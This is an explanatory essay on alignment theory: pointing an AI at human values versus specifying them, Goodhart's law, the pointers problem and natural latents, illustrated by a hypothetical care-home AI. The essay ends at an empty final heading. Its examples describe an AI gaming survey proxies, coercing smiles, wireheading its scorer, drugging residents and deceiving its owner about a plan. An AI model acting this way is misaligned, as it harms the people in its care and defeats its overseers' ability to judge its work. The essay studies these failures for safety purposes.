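# Pointing an AI at Human Values Instead of Specifying Them

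## Writing down human values and pointing at them: the difference

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems act on what people intend and care about. Much of the work concerns a system's objective, which is what its designers build or train it to bring about. Objectives take several mathematical forms, including reward functions, loss functions and preference orderings. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley describes these as a central tool in most machine learning systems.

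The obvious way to give a machine a good objective is to write a specification, an objective whose text or formula itself determines which outcomes count as better. Some alignment proposals instead use a pointer, an objective that names something outside its own text, so that facts about that thing determine which outcomes count as better. For example, "Bring my sister soup" is a specification, while "Bring my sister whatever she ordered" is a pointer. The pointer's referent, the thing it picks out, is soup only if she ordered soup.

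### A care home and its survey

Suppose an AI runs a care home with forty elderly residents. It draws up the staff rota, plans the menus, arranges visits and decides when to call a doctor. The owners begin with a specification. Every month each resident scores comfort, company and safety from 0 to 10, and the AI has to maximize the average, over all residents, of

0.4 × comfort + 0.3 × company + 0.3 × safety.

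The owners settled on survey scores because a computer can add them up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms. Defining it in philosophical terms does not help, because those terms need defining too, and the definitions have to end in mathematical operators and memory addresses. A survey score meets that requirement, but it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that matches the intended target in familiar cases and can differ from it under optimization, the search for whichever plan scores highest.

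The formula works when the AI searches a modest range of plans. The AI notices that call bells go unanswered at night and adds a night carer, so the scores rise and the residents are better off. Problems arise when the search covers more plans, and stranger ones. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law.

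Regressional Goodhart arises from selection alone. If the AI tries fifty menus and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score was luck, so the menu will disappoint next month. In causal Goodhart, raising the proxy breaks its link with the target. Scores usually rise because residents are doing better, but serving cake and sherry ten minutes before residents fill in the forms will raise them too. In extremal Goodhart, the system moves outside the range in which anyone observed the link. In every home on record, residents who reported feeling safe may well have been thriving, but none of those homes resembled one in which nobody is allowed to stand up unaided, go outdoors or meet a stranger, which could also earn perfect safety scores. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent manipulates the proxy, such as a staffing agency that earns a bonus on the scores and coaches residents in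 how to answer. Demski and Garrabrant add that a search through a rich enough space of plans will contain adversarial strategies of its own, even without an outside agent.

They also suggest that as optimization increases, the four types tend to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If that is right, a formula's success in a year-long trial with weak software is poor evidence that it will work with stronger software.

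One response is to keep the formula but search less hard. Demski and Garrabrant describe a method for this called quantilization. The owners take a trusted pool of plans, such as those that human managers have actually carried out, keep the top fraction *f* by the formula's ranking, and have the AI pick one of those at random. If the formula's scores for plans in the trusted pool are off by at most *c* on average, the chosen plan's score will be too high by at most *c*/*f* in expectation, because in the worst case all the error is in the plans that survived the cut. With an average error of 0.2 points and a cut at the top tenth, the bound is two points. Cutting at the top twentieth should yield better-scoring plans, but it doubles the bound to four points. The owners still need a trusted pool and an honest estimate of *c*.

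### How much a formula would have to contain

A proxy can also fail because of what it leaves out. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a stated condition comes true. Its owner wants to save their mother from a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the owner sets it to increase the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner had ruled out explosions, the mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Pressing the device's regret button counts heavily against an outcome, but a falling beam kills the owner before they can press it. Each patch rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible, because the device has none of the owner's judgment about burns, trauma, the family dog and much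 else. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) supposes for the sake of argument that human values are a sum of hundreds of components, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ and so on. A list of ten principles captures at best rough versions of the first ten. The remaining components have no weight in the machine's choices, so any gain in a listed value, however slight, justifies any loss in an unlisted one. The care-home survey, for example, has no question about privacy, so the AI puts a camera in every bathroom to raise safety scores slightly.

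In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay on wishes concerns how complex a thing one would have to get an AI to want, and that it makes no claim about what an AI could predict or understand, including what people value. This leaves room for a different approach, because a system might have a detailed and accurate picture of what is good for the residents even though its objective consists of three survey questions.

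### Three things to point at

That picture belongs to the AI's world model, its internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. A model trained on novels, nursing manuals and letters of complaint may represent far more about a good day in old age than the owners could ever write down. Residents carry information about their own good as well. A pointer is an attempt to use such information where it already lies. The owners might replace their formula with any of these:

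- *"Whatever residents' doing well is in your own model of the world."* The referent is a concept that the AI has learned.
- *"What these residents want."* The referent is in the people, and the AI has to infer it. The usual methods work back from behaviour, on the assumption that people act to get what they value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that the inference should also run from some values to others. A resident who always saves a chair for newcomers probably minds whether they are lonely, including on days when there is no chair to save.
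- *"What they would want after informed reflection."* The referent is the result of an idealized process that nobody has carried out. The best-known proposal of this type is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had developed further together.

None of these phrases determines by itself what it refers to. "These residents" might or might not include someone staying for two weeks, and "want" might cover what people say, what they choose, or what they would choose if they were not in pain. A pointer's reference rule is whatever determines which thing it picks out, and every working system has one, whether or not anybody wrote it down. A label does not supply this rule. Yudkowsky remarks that one could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it pictures a man replaced by a potted plant and interprets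 the waving of the leaves. Whether a good reference rule would amount to a definition of human values is disputed. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that the lack of a satisfactory definition hampers the design of machines meant to learn values.

### Telling a pointer from a specification

We can tell whether an objective points at human values or writes them down by asking whether it would rank outcomes differently if people valued different things. The wording of the objective has to stay fixed in this test, since owners with different concerns would have written a different formula. The outcomes also have to be complete, including details as small as the forms in a filing cabinet.

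Suppose one home is quiet, with private rooms and meals on trays, and another is noisy, with long tables and a choir. These residents love company, so "what these residents want" ranks the noisy home first, but it would have ranked the quiet one first if they had loved solitude. The survey formula's ranking would have stayed the same, because the formula uses only the numbers on the forms, which are already part of the description of each outcome.

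Yudkowsky's 2004 essay gives an even simpler example. Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond". If someone moved the diamond to another box, that phrase would refer to the new box, but the meaning of "box A" wouldn't change.

"What they would want after informed reflection" passes the test, provided that different starting values would lead to different conclusions. "Whatever residents' doing well is in your own model of the world" also passes, but less directly. If people had valued other things, they would have written and done other things, and an AI trained on that record would have formed a different concept. This indirect link can fail at more points. For example, a peculiarity of these forty residents may not affect the AI's concept at all if it left no trace in the training data or in anything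 the AI has since observed.

"Maximize the rating residents give" is harder to classify because it is a specification built on a proxy but can behave like a pointer. If residents had loved solitude, they would have rated quiet rooms higher, and the AI would have provided them. That would have changed which actions produce high ratings, but the objective would still have ranked outcomes by their ratings. In one home, the residents may be lonely while every form shows a ten because a carer guided the pen. In another, the residents may be content while the forms show eights. The objective ranks the lonely home first, and would do so whatever the residents valued. It behaves like a pointer as long as the ratings reflect what residents care about, but a strong optimizer has every reason to interfere with that connection.

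The test sorts objectives by kind and gives no verdict on their safety. "Give these residents the opposite of what they want" passes.

### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Margaret likes the garden" uses a name to talk about a woman. "'Margaret' has eight letters" mentions the name, and would be true even if no Margaret had ever lived in the home. Demski and Garrabrant tentatively suggest that a mistake similar to confusing the two underlies one of the standard failures of AI objectives.

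Suppose the owners have a program that takes a full description of a month in the home and accurately scores how well the residents fared. One way to build the AI is to have it choose whichever plan will make the program return the highest number. Its best plan is then to rewrite the program, which is an example of what researchers call wireheading, or satisfying an objective by tampering with whatever measures or defines success. The other way is to have the AI predict the month each plan would lead to and score that prediction with the program as it stands today. Rewriting the program now scores badly, because it leads to a month full of neglected residents. Dewey (2011) examined this contrast in *Learning What to Value* and called the second design an observation-utility maximizer. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent in the first design keeps working against each safeguard added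 to it, and that the second design removes the problem.

An AI that follows a pointer to people's values ranks outcomes by what people want, not by a word, record or reading that stands for those wants. The phrase comes from programming, where a pointer is a stored memory address and following it means fetching what is kept there. In the care home, nobody has the accurate scoring program. The wants are in the residents, whom the AI can influence. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking the drug. An AI that had correctly located value in human beings might still hand it out, because people who want only the drug are easy to satisfy. "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked", they write. The owners could prevent this by tying the pointer to what residents want today, but then a resident who later changed her mind would no longer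 have a say. Demski and Garrabrant call the general goal a stable pointer to value, an indirect reference that does not reward tampering with the thing it refers to. They concede that the use/mention diagnosis suggests no obvious way to build one.

### How the idea developed

In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wanted to "refer the question back to humanity", so that the outcome would not depend on the moral principles the programmers happened to favour. In 2011 Dewey proposed value learners, agents that maximize a utility function they do not know at the start, given only an account of what counts as evidence about it. Bostrom's 2014 book introduced many more readers to the difficulty of defining values directly. A general name for the alternative is indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a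 rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, shifted attention from values to pointing itself. He argued that people value things they infer rather than observe, and that it is unclear what in the world, if anything, those things correspond to. Wentworth took the name from earlier posts by Demski, who replied in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) that it covers a cluster of related problems, and that Wentworth had stated one of them more exactly than anyone had before.

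## The pointers problem: people value things they infer and do not observe

The owners of the care home want the residents to be content, but they can't observe contentment directly. They infer it from faces, appetites and who turns up for cards, which makes it a latent variable in their world model. Trees, cars and other people are latent variables too, since only light reaches the eye. Wentworth builds the argument of *The Pointers Problem* on the fact that people value such variables. If most of what people care about is latent, an AI that follows a pointer into someone's mind will find values framed in terms of that person's own world model. It will still have to work out which things in the world those values are about.

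### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that people's values concern the state of the world, not their sense data. An owner on holiday still wants the residents to be well, although she cannot see or hear anything in the home. Some of what people value therefore depends on facts they will never learn. Wentworth adds that more thinking or more data of the usual kind would not always reveal these facts, because things that look the same from outside may differ inside in ways that matter. For example, a smile of pleasure and a fixed grin can look identical in a photograph.

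People represent the world through fairly coarse latent variables. The owner cares whether the residents are content, and even with a complete record of every molecule in the building, she would still need some way to infer that. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so their values can't take a full physical description as input.

People also care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates of them. If an AI fools the owner into believing that the home is happy, she has not got what she wanted. In a later review of his essay, Wentworth gives the example of someone who pays to have their name etched on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system. If a technician takes the plaque off at the last minute, the customer may never find out, but they cared about the plaque actually being on the spacecraft.

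The last premise is that the variables may not correspond to anything outside the person's model of the world. For example, someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to actually be happy, even though ghosts don't exist.

This is hard to reconcile with wanting the true value of a variable, which assumes there is a fact about the variable apart from anyone's estimate. Outside the model, there may be no such fact. Wentworth calls it a type error to speak of values "actually being satisfied". Programmers get a type error when they give a function the wrong kind of input, such as a photograph instead of a number. A person's value function takes items from that person's model as input, so it can't be applied to the world until some rule connects the world to the model.

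### A formal version

To show that the trouble does not come from human irrationality, Wentworth replaces the human with an ideal decision-maker. Its world model is a causal graph, a set of variables X = (X₁, X₂, X₃, …) with arrows running from causes to effects and never in a circle. A few of the variables are observations or actions, and most are latent. A utility function u(X) scores each way the variables could turn out. The agent chooses the action A that maximizes

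E[u(X) | do(A)].

E is the average over everything the model leaves uncertain. do(A) means that the agent takes action A, which is different from learning that A happened. For example, homes that frequently call the doctor have sicker residents than most, but calling the doctor does not make anyone sick.

No agent can represent the whole world at once, so its world model uses lazy evaluation. It stores rules for generating variables and computes each one only when needed, much as a short program can define an infinite list. The agent can treat utility the same way. Suppose u is a sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …, with one term for each person on Earth, and a decision affects only the third person. The agent compares f(X₃) under each option without computing the total. In this sense, someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking of them.

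Lazy evaluation causes humans little trouble, because most human decisions have predictable effects on only a few terms. An AI that can reorganize a health service or a food supply affects many terms, and no human has ever estimated most of them, even roughly.

### Choosing by the owner's estimate

Suppose one owner cares only about how many residents are content, and judges this by their smiles. In her model, P(content | smile) = 0.9 and P(content | no smile) = 0.2. The AI is considering two plans. Plan A adds carers in the evening and lets residents keep their own hours. Plan B pays staff a bonus for each resident who is smiling when the owner's camera passes.

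| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents smiling | 70% | 95% |
| Owner's estimate of the share who are content | 0.69 | 0.865 |
| Residents truly content | 80% | 30% |

The estimates follow from her two probabilities:

Plan A: 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.69

Plan B: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865

An AI that maximizes her estimate picks plan B. In a home of 40, plan B leaves 12 people content, while plan A would have left 32.

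Under plan B, 38 residents smile, but at most 12 of them can be content, so the true probability that a smiling resident is content has dropped to 0.32 or less. The owner's figure of 0.9 may have been right for smiles that nobody was paid to produce. Her model also underestimates how many residents are content under plan A, where 28 smile and 32 are content. At least 4 of the 12 who aren't smiling must be content, which is a third of them, while she assumed a fifth.

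Smiles are the owner's only evidence of contentment. As long as she decides for herself, she would make exactly the same choices if she cared only about smiles and gave each smiling resident 0.9 points and each unsmiling one 0.2. The two sets of values lead to different choices when she hands the decision to a system that can see more than she can, or that can produce smiles without making residents content.

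One repair is to have the owner rank plans instead of pictures of the results. The AI then chooses its actions A to maximize E[u(X) | do(A)], with the expectation taken under the owner's model, because u has no meaning outside it. Wentworth says this works only if she can trace all of a plan's consequences, her model predicts them correctly, and the plan fits into her model in the first place. Genetic engineering, for example, would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model. The owner will reject plan B if the AI describes it frankly as a scheme for coaxing smiles, but she may well apply her 0.9 if the AI describes it as a revised bonus structure with a forecast of 95% smiling. A good record of prediction would not protect her, because people usually judge a model by how well it predicts observations, and a model could forecast every smile correctly while being wrong about contentment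 throughout.

Another repair is to model the owner's beliefs explicitly. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe each course of events by features, such as contentment, and separate how far a feature is present from how far the human believes it is. If R is how much the human likes each feature,

true worth = Σ (strength present × R)

human's rating = Σ (strength the human believes present × R).

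Suppose the owner gives a smiling resident 9 points and an unsmiling one 2. An AI that knows her two probabilities can work out that a content resident is worth 10 points to her, since 9/0.9 and 2/0.2 both equal 10. If the AI can tell who is content, it scores plan A at 8 points per resident and plan B at 3, and picks A.

The recovery can fail when there are more features. If she also cares about safety, and always infers the same degree of safety and contentment from a face, we can learn only the sum of the two weights from her ratings, so we can't tell how she would score a home that is safe but miserable. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all possible observations linearly span the combinations of features that can occur.

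The proof assumes that the AI has an exact model of her beliefs. Lang and Forré relax this to a model whose features translate linearly into hers in a way that fits her beliefs. They also assume that every course of events contains some definite amount of each feature she cares about. These assumptions cover an owner who is wrong about who is content, but not a person who cares most about the happiness of ghosts.

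### Unseen killings, strangers and ghosts

Wentworth's essay opens with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a remote country. Unless the pictures show it, the person ranks that world equal to a peaceful one. A few pictures contain news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds lower, so the AI infers that people dislike mass graves in the news. Nobody is malicious or irrational, but the AI has not yet learned what people care about, so it can't tell what to show them, and people can't correct omissions they don't notice.

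Another difficulty is that our choices will never noticeably affect the happiness of some strangers, so those choices carry no information about how much we value it. This is true even for an ideal decision-maker, and every attempt to infer values from behavior has this gap.

Better observation would help with the genocide, but with ghosts there is nothing to observe. One could answer that if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to make them happy. Demski responds with a harder case, a society in which people try to please the ghosts of their ancestors and justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in those terms. Even this need not be a problem if each person already has a settled way of revising their values on learning the truth, because the AI can infer that too. It becomes one when people would not trust their own reaction. They might keep their values and drop the explanation.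 They might drop everything the ghosts had justified and keep pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might go through their values one at a time, asking which they would have held anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted. "What these people value" refers to something different in each case, and they would need philosophical help to choose.

Wentworth states the pointers problem as a question: which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what does "correspond" mean? The name comes from how these variables feel to the person whose model contains them. "Tree" feels like a pointer to something outside, not an entry in a model, and sometimes such a variable does point to something. Trees share a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so examining one tells you about others, and an alien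 could notice the same pattern. "Perpetual motion machine" probably has no referent. Wentworth's essay does not give the conditions under which two minds must share a concept.

It does describe a dilemma. If the AI plans with the human's model, it will predict badly wherever the human does, and it may choose plan B. If it plans with its own model, that model may lack the variables that the human's values depend on. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had warned earlier that flaws in an AI's model could distort the values it infers. Wentworth considers the pointers problem worse, because designers can improve the AI's model but can't choose the human's.

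### Demski's five problems

Demski's reply divides the cluster of related problems into five, with Goodhart's law in the background of them all.

- *Amplified values.* People lack the capacity to judge whole worlds, so "what they value" has to mean something like what they would judge with more capacity, and it is hard to say what that means. An AI with a perfect copy of the owner's judgment would still find plans that look good to her and aren't. Proposals for amplifying judgment include coherent extrapolated volition, debates between AIs with a human judge, and a recursive scheme in which a person answers with the help of others who have the same kind of help.
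- *Compressed pointers.* Designers need a small amount of information that will lead a system to learn human values, and the resulting goal could be far simpler than the values it serves.
- *Identifiability.* Many different sets of values fit the same human behavior, and unlimited data may not single out the right one.
- *Ontology mismatch.* An AI that had somehow extracted a person's values exactly might be unable to act on them, because its world model lacks the things in terms of which those values are framed.
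- *Wireheading and manipulation.* An AI that is still uncertain about people's values may gain by changing them, as with the drug that leaves people wanting nothing else.

Under this scheme, the unseen genocide is mainly a failure of amplification, the example of the strangers raises the problem of identifiability, and the ghosts are a case of ontology mismatch, which Demski regards as the essay's main subject. Progress on one of these problems can fail to help with the others. Suppose an AI learned with certainty that the owner values contentment most. If its model of the home contained only hormone levels, nerve signals and sleep records, it would still have to work out how contentment relates to them before it knew what to do.

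### When the AI's model has no such thing

Ontology mismatch was studied earlier as a problem for a single agent. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in its model at all, and it can no longer use its goal to rank outcomes. In a review of Wentworth's essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy notes that both problems involve translating a utility function from one model to another, although De Blanc considers one agent that changes its model and Wentworth considers two agents with different models.

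Defining an agent's goal over its sense data would avoid the crisis, because the form of its inputs stays the same however its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because any goal defined this way is only a proxy for the effects on the world that the agent's builders care about.

Demski's more familiar example is depression, which people talk about as a hidden condition that produces low mood, bad sleep, poor appetite and other symptoms. Many psychologists think there is no such single condition, only symptoms that keep one another going. Both models may fit the same data. With five symptoms, a model that connects every pair needs ten links, while a model with one hidden cause needs five. A mind has good reasons to adopt the hidden variable if it fits the data equally well, is simpler to describe and is quicker to use, even if the condition doesn't exist. But people who adopt the variable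 for convenience then come to care about it, and they want depression gone.

Suppose that an AI in the care home represents every symptom and link in detail but has no variable for depression. Its better model should make it more helpful. But it could also try to convince everyone that depression has been cured, which is one way to influence a variable that exists only in other people's models. Or it could use the cruder human model and help less than it could with its own.

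### Translating or tracking

Wentworth proposes finding out what the variables in the human's model of the world correspond to, and having the AI use those things as the inputs to the human's value function. On this view, the AI needs a good translation between the human's model and its own.

De Blanc tested a mechanical way to translate an agent's goal from an old model of the world to a new one. In a small example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A program searches for two maps, one from the new model to the old and one back, that make each model as good as possible at simulating the other and at predicting what the agent will see. In the best of ten runs, the map from new to old matched the ends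 with the ends, the second square with the second and the fourth with the third. It split the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal assigns a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as one would hope.

The goal was easy to carry over from one model to the other because the agent has a separate sensor reading for the right-hand end. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square of four, the same mapping would have given 1 to the second square of five and 0.503 to the middle one. The 0.503 comes from the fit between the two models and has no basis in the original goal. Contentment is more like the second square than the right-hand end, because no sensor reading identifies it directly. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

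Demski has two objections to translation in general. The first is that there may be no good translation between two models, and a procedure that looks for the best available one will return something anyway. Demski would prefer a target that fails gracefully. The second is from the perspective of the person being helped. Someone who wants to be rid of depression wants an AI whose estimates track the truth about depression, as they understand the word, and has no particular interest in the closest fit between two models. In statistical terms, they need to believe that the AI's estimate of the variable correlates robustly with its true value.

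Correlation with the person's own estimate would be the wrong requirement, because an AI can achieve it by deceiving the person. Under plan B, an AI that reports 0.865 agrees perfectly with the owner, while one that reports 0.30 is tracking contentment.

People can also come to trust someone else's estimate over their own. Demski gives the example of a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are over their own, without first learning the theory. Demski therefore proposes that AIs maximize values using models that, "according to human beliefs, track the things we care about well". The AI can then use a model far better than any human's, while humans still decide what counts as better.

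Wentworth agreed in a comment on Demski's proposal that something like it seems unavoidable at some level, which narrows their disagreement. The original essay seems to treat correspondence as a fact about two models that a clever enough method could discover. Demski thinks it is partly up to the people whose values are at stake, because a hidden variable may not exist objectively, in which case only they can say what a more accurate account of it would be. Demski allows that an AI that had learned human standards well enough might stop using the word "depression" and restate the concern in new terms, if those standards permitted it.

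The proposal works only as well as people can judge who deserves trust. A convincing quack with forged diplomas would pass the same test as the psychiatrist. Demski points out that people can examine the AI's design, though not everything it has learned, for signs that it is trying to fool them. This protects them only to the extent that they understand the design.

In the same review of Wentworth's essay, Kosoy suggests a third approach, based on the observation that people are learners and have no fixed world model. The agent starts with a loose model that contains the things it values and leaves most else unspecified. Every detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map from its states to the states of the loose model, which determine the reward. The agent can then have definite values before it knows which hypothesis is true. However, the loose model never changes, so a person whose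 loose model assumed that ghosts exist could consider only hypotheses with ghosts in them.

Kosoy also asks how an AI given the user's starting beliefs as well as the user's values could do better than a user who already acts nearly as well as those beliefs allow. The suggested answer is that the AI has different inputs and outputs, including access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider a richer range of hypotheses.

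### Whether there is one value function to point at

The formal setting gives each person a single function u, but Alex Turner doubts that people have one. He and Quintin Pope developed shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarizes it. In this theory, human values are shards, which are influences on decisions that past rewards shaped and particular contexts activate. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke, then carry more weight in similar situations.

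Commenting on Demski's essay, Turner applies this to the ghosts. A few of a person's shards take the ghost variable as an input. When the person learns that there are no ghosts, that input switches to false. The other shards, including those that lead the person to protect their family, influence decisions as before. Turner grants that one could contrive a mind in which most values depend on a variable that learning will delete, but is not very worried about the possibility.

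This is a good answer to the story about ancestors. People may sincerely justify honesty by appeal to ghosts even though years of ordinary dealings are what keep them honest. It answers the depression example less well, because there the AI's model may also lack contentment, company and dignity, which would leave no shards with their inputs intact. Turner's account also keeps much of Wentworth's. Shards take variables in a world model as inputs, so someone who wants to serve them still has to ask what those variables refer to. Turner's account does drop the sum u and the idea that helping a person means maximizing a function in their head.

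*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* treats most human values as highly contextual but still as psychological facts about a person. It represents them with a function V(o) that assigns values to outcomes.

Charlie Steiner denies that there is any such unique set of facts. In the five-essay series *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner argues that humans are physical systems and that one can ascribe preferences to a physical system only by choosing a way to model it. Even complete knowledge of someone's brain would leave several acceptable models. Since all of them can be acceptable at once, they need not be competing guesses at a hidden truth, to be weighted by probability.

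Suppose a resident, Margaret, says every day that she wants to go home but spends every evening happily playing cards. She might be modeled as wanting her old house or as wanting familiar company. In an ordinary week, an AI would provide much the same things under either model: her own armchair, the same table and the same three friends. But if the AI could build an exact replica of her house with nobody else in it, she would want it under the first model and not the second. Steiner sees the same ambiguity in the ghost example. Someone who lights incense for the ghosts might also be doing it to conform, or because they like incense. If there are no ghosts, some of these other explanations may belong in an account of what the person values.

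If Steiner is right, the premise that people want the true value of their utility needs restating, because there is no single true value for an estimate to miss. According to *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay of the series, an AI can still go wrong by modeling people in ways they object to, settling disagreements between models in ways they dislike, or pushing the world into states where describing people as having preferences stops making sense. Steiner accepts that this standard is circular, since it uses people's preferences about how others model them to choose a model of their preferences.

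Plan B is still a mistake on this view, because by any reasonable model of the forty residents, they are better off under plan A. Steiner grants that speaking as if people had true values does no harm when they are plainly wrong about what a proxy will produce. Ontology mismatch also remains a problem, and Steiner lists as unsolved how an AI could represent human preferences in a way that lets it compare them across ontologies.

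This gives the AI a larger target than a single point, since it can aim for what Steiner calls "the fuzzy blob of values" that one could reasonably ascribe to people. It should also avoid strange situations, in which the acceptable models of a person no longer agree. One reader of the essay objected that sometimes every option is strange, because new technology will make the future differ from the past whatever anyone does.

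## When two minds share a concept: the natural latent theorem

The pointers problem leaves open what it takes for a variable in a person's model of the world to correspond to something in an AI's model. The best-developed answer is a theorem about when one mind's latent variables determine another's. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains why an AI that follows human values would need such a correspondence. The AI needs its own version of each human concept, and its goals have to connect to that version. It would not be enough for the AI to record how people use the concept, as an anthropologist records what villagers call a curse.

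The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a reason to doubt that such a match is always possible. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have entirely different internal structures. This may be true of the two models of depression.

In practice, people do share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. The number of possible one-megabyte pictures has more than two million digits, so a few pictures labelled "dog" are compatible with a vast range of meanings. A child must have noticed dogs as a kind of thing before hearing the word. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the more general claim that many kinds of mind in the same environment will settle on roughly the same concepts. The theorem is narrower and gives the conditions under which one mind can be sure that its concepts translate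 into another's.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment, including two observable parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant regions of a tank of gas. They assign the same probabilities to everything they could observe in the two parts, although they may disagree about the rest of the world. They also agree on what belongs to each part.

Each agent has a latent variable that explains whatever connection there is between the parts. A latent M is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent given M:

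P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M).

Early rolls of a loaded die, for example, help predict later ones, but only because they reveal the die's bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about later rolls from the early ones.

A latent R is redundant if either part is enough to recover it, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across patches of a photograph of its frame. Real cases are usually approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell also state the condition in terms of entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. R is redundant to within ε if

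H(R | X₁) ≤ ε and H(R | X₂) ≤ ε.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is close to being one. Each region gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, so it is redundant. It is also nearly a mediator between distant regions, because chaotic motion wipes out almost every other connection between them. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in the other. The regions must be well apart because neighbouring ones affect each other directly.

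### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem states that if M is a mediator between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant across them, then M determines R. M contains all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. R can be recovered from either one alone, so it is part of that shared information and can be recovered from M.

A short argument by contradiction shows why this works in the exact case. Suppose some value of M left it open whether R was "hot" or "cold". Since the parts are independent given M, there would be some chance that X₁ indicated hot while X₂ indicated cold. But redundancy requires the two parts always to agree about R, so every value of M must determine R.

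If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits and redundancy to within ε₂, the theorem becomes

H(R | M) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority side is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same majority side.

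The exceptions are coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is uncertain only for biases between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. These make up 6% of the possibilities, and for them the majority has about one bit of uncertainty, so the average should be near 0.06 bits. An exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the first majority, compared with almost a full bit for someone who doesn't. Carol can read that majority from the first batch without error, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and treating them separately halves the bound.

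The theorem does not work in reverse. "Mostly heads" could mean a bias of 0.6 or 0.9, so the majority does not determine the bias and is not a natural latent. The bias is approximately a natural latent, because each large batch gives a similar estimate of it. If the observables were single flips, there would be no natural latent, since one flip gives far too little information about the bias.

### What Alice can guarantee

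Suppose Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. If hers is a natural latent, it is redundant, so by the theorem any mediator determines it, including Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ cannot learn more about it from X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her latent would have to be a function of X₂ as well. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, since either part alone determines it. It is also a mediator by assumption, so it is a natural latent.

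Bob is like the AI that records symptoms and the links between them but has no variable for depression. If the symptoms were divided into two groups and each group alone showed whether someone was depressed, the AI could work this out from its own records. If both groups were needed to tell, the theorem would not guarantee a translation.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, since Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's does not. If both agents use natural latents for the same two parts, each latent determines the other, so both carry the same information. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable, which Wentworth and Lorell take as a reason to expect minds to converge. Their intuition, which they have not proved, is that a mind with limited room for passing information along would tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a mind that must not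 depend on any single input would tend to track what is redundant. Even where a translation exists, Alice and Bob still have to find it.

### Trying it on contentment

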